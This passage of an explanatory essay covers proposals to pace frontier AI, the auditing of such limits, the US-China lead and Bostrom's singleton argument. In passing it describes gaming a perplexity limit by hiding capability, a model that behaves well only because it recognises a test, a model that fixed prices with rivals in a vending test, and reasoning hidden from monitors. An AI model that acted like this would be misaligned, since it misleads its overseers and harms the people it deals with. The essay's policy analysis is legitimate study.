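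OpenAI also said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. The proposal doesn't yet solve this problem. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it leaves open where the first limit lies, who would check it, and what would happen to a company that crossed it. The two countries in the first example stopped racing only because an outside body could fine them.

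OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had earlier called for something closer to such a body, an international authority that could inspect systems and require audits. It also raised the possibility of a cap on how much AI capability could grow each year.

Amodei's plan, which Diario TI compares with OpenAI's, is a law that would let public agencies or licensed testers block a model's training or release. It would also make his recommended waiting period of 60 to 90 days compulsory. A law can bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, and it avoids the problem that competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presents his principles as a minimum.

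### Why the suggested measure is easy to game

OpenAI would define its limits partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. If a model typically gives a probability of one quarter to the word that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4. Developers measure perplexity after *pretraining*, when a model learns from huge amounts of text. They often use its logarithm, called *loss*. Lower is better for both.

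Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the comparison below, which uses a capability score that combines many tests.

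| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | about 0.904 | 127 |
| **o1** | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 149 |
| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against any loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was considerably more capable.

The measure is also easy to game. A developer facing this limit would want a worse score than its model deserves, which is much easier to get than a better one. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks developers could raise a model's loss by changing how they train it, at almost no cost and without making it weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. The model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because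 it assigns zero probability to a letter that occurs in the test.

A developer could do the same thing less conspicuously. Suppose a rare, unimportant symbol makes up one in every thousand symbols in the test, and the developer trains the model to give it a probability of e^(−100), which is practically zero. This adds 100/1,000, or 0.1, to the average loss and so raises perplexity by about 10 percent, even though the model predicts everything else as well as before.

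Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. 凤凰网 reports evidence from Anthropic that flaws in the company's reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Larger pretrained models also did slightly better in Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of four models, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. However, a model may behave well only because it recognizes that it is being tested.

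There is still a reason to measure loss, as Pachocki does. Kaplan acknowledges that a stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning internally, where people can't read it. Loss may therefore indicate something about how hard a model is to monitor, even though it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do.

Larsen and colleagues favor the limits despite their flaws. They expect people to notice blatant cheating and improve the standard, and they think a modest rule would make stricter ones easier to add. They worry more about an *overhang*, a stock of improvements that companies have discovered but aren't yet allowed to use. If researchers find improvements worth 10 points of capability each year, a company that broke the agreement after two years of compliance could jump 20 points almost at once, so the temptation to cheat grows the longer everyone complies. Someone could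 also steal the unused methods. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining methods as well.

Kaplan would also track the finished model's abilities, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) likewise wants closer attention to monitoring and to AI's share of the work of building new models.

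### Checking that rivals comply

Better inspection can allow milder penalties. In the example of the two countries, a country gains 2 units by racing, so a fine of 3 units stops it if inspectors always catch the offender. If they catch only half of offenders, the fine must exceed 4 units. If they catch one in ten, it must exceed 20, which is twice a country's yearly income and probably impossible to collect.

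Outsiders can see very little at present. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original starting date for the training run the company postponed, and that nobody outside will see the day the run begins. The same post adds that Anthropic had already mentioned a delay in a document for investors, where a false statement carries legal risk. Such a disclosure is therefore some evidence that a company did what it announced, though not that the delay made anyone safer.

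Larsen and colleagues would check a limit on perplexity by having auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Even then, auditors might struggle to tell cheating from an ordinary change of method. Companies would also have to trust the auditors with their most valuable secrets.

Governments can't expect rivals abroad to give them that much access, so they may have to monitor chips and electricity instead, as OpenAI suggested in 2023. But according to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, some far fewer. A treaty that counted only training runs above that size would miss those models, and it would miss more each year as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given result fell to a third every year, a result that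 took 10^26 operations would take about 10^25 two years later. Inspectors would do better to monitor everything a large data center does, but that requires far more access than counting chips.

### Slowing down when China might not

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because projects tied to the Chinese Communist Party would otherwise pull ahead. The size of the lead and how a slowdown would change it are therefore very important.

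ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American work. They train their models on the output of American models and copy methods American companies have already tested. If American companies held each new model back for six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from, so the true gap might hardly change.

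Giving up computing power might also set a company back less than it seems. If each step forward takes ten times as much computing power as the last, a company that gives up half its computing power falls back only about 0.3 of a step. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down by restricting its companies' resources and still stay ahead, even without a treaty.

This would help only for a while if Chinese companies then built equally dangerous systems, though it does weaken the claim that any restraint gives them the lead. But politicians might not accept the argument, whatever the numbers. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. If politicians always want a larger lead, they will never agree to slow down. The measures used to enlarge the lead, such as export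 controls and faster American research, may also make China more hostile and the race more intense. If a government said in advance how large a lead would be enough, others could at least check whether it kept its promise to slow down.

### AI systems that can negotiate

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) proposed a field of research on how AI could help people and machines cooperate, for example by understanding each other's interests and making promises others can believe. As policy, this would mean funding such research before governments and companies entrust important negotiations to AI, and testing how the systems behave in disputes. The tests could naturally include the methods for safer bargaining described earlier.

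Commitments are the hardest part to get right. In the earlier example of two states that share a resource, B gains 30 units by attacking next year instead of keeping its promise. Suppose B designs its AI to keep the promise. A has little reason to trust the promise if B's government can still switch the AI off, but removing the off switch would take away an important safeguard against error. B could instead deposit more than 30 units with a neutral party and lose them if it attacked. This would give B a reason to keep its promise without giving up the off switch, but the neutral party would have to be strong enough to withhold the deposit from a state that was about to become very powerful.

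Dafoe and his colleagues warned that skills for cooperation can also help a group exclude or coerce others. The model that fixed prices with its rivals in the vending machine test is a small example. Rules could require negotiating systems to refuse to make extortionate threats, but a less scrupulous state could ignore those rules. This research therefore helps less with parties that profit from threats than with those that want a deal.

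### Who may take what in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national claims and requires governments to authorize and supervise what their companies do in space. But a 2015 United States law lets American companies own and sell the materials they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that more than 50 countries have signed since 2020, state that extraction is not inherently a claim to territory. A 1979 agreement called for an international system to manage the moon's resources, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

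Under this system, a company can't own an asteroid, but some countries let it own whatever it digs out first, which rewards speed. This has little effect while space mining is hardly practical, but it could become very important once machines can build more machines in space. Agreeing on how to divide the resources before anyone can use them would remove them from the competition. As with the windfall clause, countries may find it easier to agree while they don't know who will be ahead.

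They could also agree to wait. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates that people lose access to about one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe each year because the universe is expanding. If everyone waited a thousand years before leaving for the stars, they would lose only about one part in 5 million. But a party that left early could take the best places before the others started. The present treaty isn't strong enough to prevent this, since any member can withdraw with a year's notice.

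Bostrom suggests that a world order able to enforce a delay could use the time to make its settlers reliable. Every settler would have a basic desire to obey certain laws and to give its descendants the same desire, and checks would become stricter as technology improved. The stricter checks matter because small risks add up. If a line of colonies has a 1 percent chance of breaking away in each generation, it has a 63 percent chance of breaking away within 100 generations. If the risk starts at 1 percent but halves each generation, the total never exceeds 2 percent.

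This would protect a settlement plan from the selection at the frontier that Hanson describes, but it would protect a bad plan just as well. The delay would therefore also have to last long enough for people to decide what they wanted to preserve.

### Bostrom's two remedies for selection

Treaties about space would restrain competitors without changing who they are. To deal with selection itself, Bostrom considers preventing agents that care only about growth from arising, or changing what society rewards so that eudaemonic agents, who keep consciousness and worthwhile activities, can compete.

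"Value Erosion" rejects prevention as a complete solution. Even perfect copying wouldn't help if the original population contained people who would happily give up leisure and make many copies of themselves. Some people alive today surely would, and the paper sees no ethical way to remove them. It suggests prevention can play a smaller part, for example through laws against building powerful AIs with goals hostile to human values. People who modify their own minds could also authorize someone they trust to reverse a change they would not have approved of beforehand.

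The other option is to tax the activities that drive out worthwhile lives and subsidize those lives. Bostrom thinks a tax would be better than a ban because the module-renting uploads and other single-minded agents could still do the tasks they are most useful for. Many of them are harmless. A property-owning robot without feelings might even leave eudaemonic agents better off, if it added more to total wealth than it took for itself.

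A small tax is enough to stabilize the shares in the example of the savers and spenders, whose wealth grows by 3 and 2 percent a year. Suppose each group owns half of everything, and a government takes half a percent of the savers' wealth each year and gives it to the spenders. Both fortunes then grow by 2.5 percent, and each group keeps its half. If the savers' share rises above half, the same tax raises more money relative to the spenders' wealth, which then grows faster than the savers' until the shares are equal again. A tax of a tenth of a percent would stabilize the spenders' share at a tenth.

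Bostrom gives three reasons to subsidize something people value instead of leaving them to pay for it themselves. Owners may not be able to protect their property, values can drift, and there is a *free-rider problem*, in which everyone hopes others will pay. Suppose a million people would each give $10 to ensure that worthwhile lives continue in the distant future, and the necessary fund costs $5 million. They would all benefit from creating it, but each person's $10 makes almost no difference to whether it succeeds, so they may all keep their money and the fund may never be created.

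### Why a local power can't sustain this

A country that taxes its savers in this way stops selection among its citizens but not between countries. It grows by 2.5 percent a year. If an equally rich neighbor consists entirely of savers and grows by 3 percent, the taxing country's share of their combined wealth falls from half to a tenth in about 440 years.

This is why Bostrom proposes a singleton, which would have no outside competitors to overtake it if it grew more slowly. It would still need to prevent anyone inside it from becoming strong enough to overturn its basic rules.

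Bostrom's term "singleton" covers much more than a world government. His examples include a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers, a very powerful and benevolent machine, and a widely shared moral code that people enforce on one another. A singleton might barely affect daily life. It could allow most experiments, because it could step in later if one threatened its rules. It could also contain many ways of life, including some devoted entirely to growth, as long as they didn't take over.

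An order with few rules may still need to watch people closely. Suppose a hidden group controls a millionth of the world's computers and doubles its holdings every month while everyone else's stay the same. It catches up with the rest of the world in 20 months. The authorities need to notice the group early, even if they almost never have to act. Better surveillance and lie detection could make a singleton easier to create, as Bostrom observes, but they could also make it easier to abuse.

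Even a singleton might face competition from alien civilizations, and if it had slowed its own growth, it might lose to one that maximized power. Nobody knows whether any other civilization is close enough to matter, but Carlsmith suspects that none is, because life may be extremely rare.

### What a power without rivals could do

Carlsmith sees a dilemma between too little control and too much. Without control, the most competitive values may win even if almost everyone dislikes them. But control requires somebody to decide which values may grow, and to act against new ones before they become powerful. People who call for control tend to imagine the version they would choose, but they may get a much worse one.

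The founders of a singleton could have bad values, or ordinary values with serious mistakes. A world order that fixed its morals in 1700 would probably have accepted slavery and denied women most legal rights. People in a divided world could found a society that rejected those ideas, and others could see how it turned out. A singleton could permit the same experiments, but its rulers would have to tolerate people who thought they were wrong.

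The worst danger of a singleton is tyranny. Tyrannies have ended when foreign armies defeated them, soldiers refused orders, or a ruler died and the successors disagreed. A singleton would have no foreign enemies, and obedient AI soldiers would not refuse orders. Finnveden and colleagues' work on lock-in suggests that AI could also preserve the ruler's values after the ruler's death. Bostrom accepts that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. He says that whether only a singleton could ultimately solve the problem is a separate question from what to promote now.

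Giving the power to a machine would not avoid this choice, because someone has to decide what the machine will value. Some people in the AI industry expect to hand control to aligned AIs anyway. thezvi opposes this in *Being Against Handoverism*, but finds the known alternatives worse or unstable, except for not building superintelligence at all. The post also discusses Boaz Barak's proposal to keep people in charge by ensuring that aligned AIs stay ahead of misaligned ones. That would require limiting the speed of progress, which brings back the problem of making rivals comply.

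The case for dividing power among independent groups is that they can resist one another's mistakes and people can leave one for another. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* similarly calls a future with widely distributed power safer. An AI company has an interest in saying so, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. Dividing power also preserves the competition that causes value erosion, so supporters still need a way to restrain the most damaging kinds of competition.

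One compromise is to divide control over the shared institution. Suppose five independent blocs must vote before it uses force. Each has a 10 percent chance of supporting an abuse of power and a 10 percent chance of blocking a necessary action.

| Votes needed to act | Chance of approving an abuse | Chance of blocking a necessary action |
|---|---|---|
| **One bloc decides alone** | 10% | 10% |
| **Three of five** | 0.9% | 0.9% |
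| **All five** | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring all five blocs to consent nearly eliminates abuse but often leaves the institution unable to act, as Baruch feared when he proposed to remove the great powers' vetoes. A majority rule makes both abuse and inaction rare, but only if the blocs err independently. If all five rely on the same AI adviser, a single flaw or hidden loyalty could mislead them all, and the chance of error could return to 10 percent.

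### Narrow limits and general ones

A general limit restricts growth, reproduction, research or settlement for everyone. A narrow limit targets the few agents that cause the problem, such as power-maximizers, and Carlsmith favors this kind despite the risks. Societies may need similar powers anyway to stop people from creating agents that enjoy cruelty or using technologies that could destroy everything.

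A participant in an online discussion of Carlsmith's argument was less worried about power-maximizers, and put the chance that defense is easier than attack in space at about 80 percent. The participant therefore guessed that ignoring power-maximizers entirely would reduce the future's value by about 20 percent. If so, complete control that prevented that entire loss would be worthwhile only if its chance of becoming a worthless tyranny was below 20 percent.

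A narrow ban might do better. If it prevents three quarters of the loss from competition and carries a 5 percent chance of tyranny, its expected value is 0.95 × 95 percent, or about 90 percent of the best possible future. Doing nothing is worth 80 percent if competition would destroy a fifth of the future's value, and general control with a 25 percent chance of tyranny is worth only 75 percent. But if competition would destroy nine tenths of that value, even general control is far better than doing nothing. Much of the disagreement about remedies therefore comes from disagreement about how bad unrestrained competition would be.

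Narrow bans on power-maximizing AIs would be hard to enforce because, by the strategy-stealing argument, a patient altruist should behave exactly like a power-maximizer until there is no more power to gain. Inspectors who looked only at behavior would have to ban both or neither. To tell them apart, inspectors would need to examine an AI's goals when it is built, which nobody can yet do reliably for complex systems. An offer of mutual restraint might provide some evidence, since an altruist would want to accept it and a power-maximizer wouldn't, but a clever power-maximizer could accept and then cheat.

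The line between pursuing growth as a means and pursuing it as an end is also blurred. A company that began by serving customers may come to value growth for its own sake, and its competitors may gradually do the same. A ban broad enough to cover all of them would start to resemble a general limit on competition. A rule against a particular act, such as destroying an inhabited planet for fuel or copying an AI without permission, is easier to apply because nobody has to establish the offender's motives.

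### Measures that don't need the whole theory

Independent audits and ways to verify agreements are useful to people with very different views of value erosion. They help with ordinary accidents and misuse, and they would also help if, as one reader told Dafoe, the real trouble is harm to outsiders. But knowing exactly how close a rival is can make a hostile race more reckless, which is a reason to reveal whether companies take precautions without revealing everything their models can do.

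Advance agreements to share gains and postpone claims in space are also fairly safe. If no great prize exists, a promise to share it gives up almost nothing. Even if Hanson's race would waste little, a short delay would waste less, as long as everyone waits. Research on bargaining is worthwhile if threats between powerful AIs are a serious danger, and much of it would be useful in ordinary negotiations too, but it becomes risky where it makes threats as credible as promises.

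The case for Bostrom's tax depends much more on a disputed mechanism. If selection works as he fears, the tax protects people who live well now from those who only accumulate wealth. But if Christiano is right about patience, some savers are altruists who plan to use their wealth better later, and the tax also takes money from them. A government could exempt owners who bind themselves to eventually spend their wealth on worthwhile lives, but it would then have to judge which lives are worthwhile and whether the owners would keep their commitment.

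The case for a singleton also assumes that selection is strong, that the gap in growth lasts, and that slower groups can't defend what they own. If any of these assumptions fails, several independent powers could preserve good values without a singleton. With a gap of one percentage point a year, a society would have centuries to find out whether the assumptions hold. If AIs can copy themselves every month, it might have less than two years, and would need a way to predict such growth.

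Measures that expire unless people renew them leave room to correct mistakes. OpenAI's limits are meant to change over time, and a law could require a fresh vote every few years. A singleton can't offer quite the same protection, because anything able to hold off every rival may also be able to ignore a deadline for giving up power.
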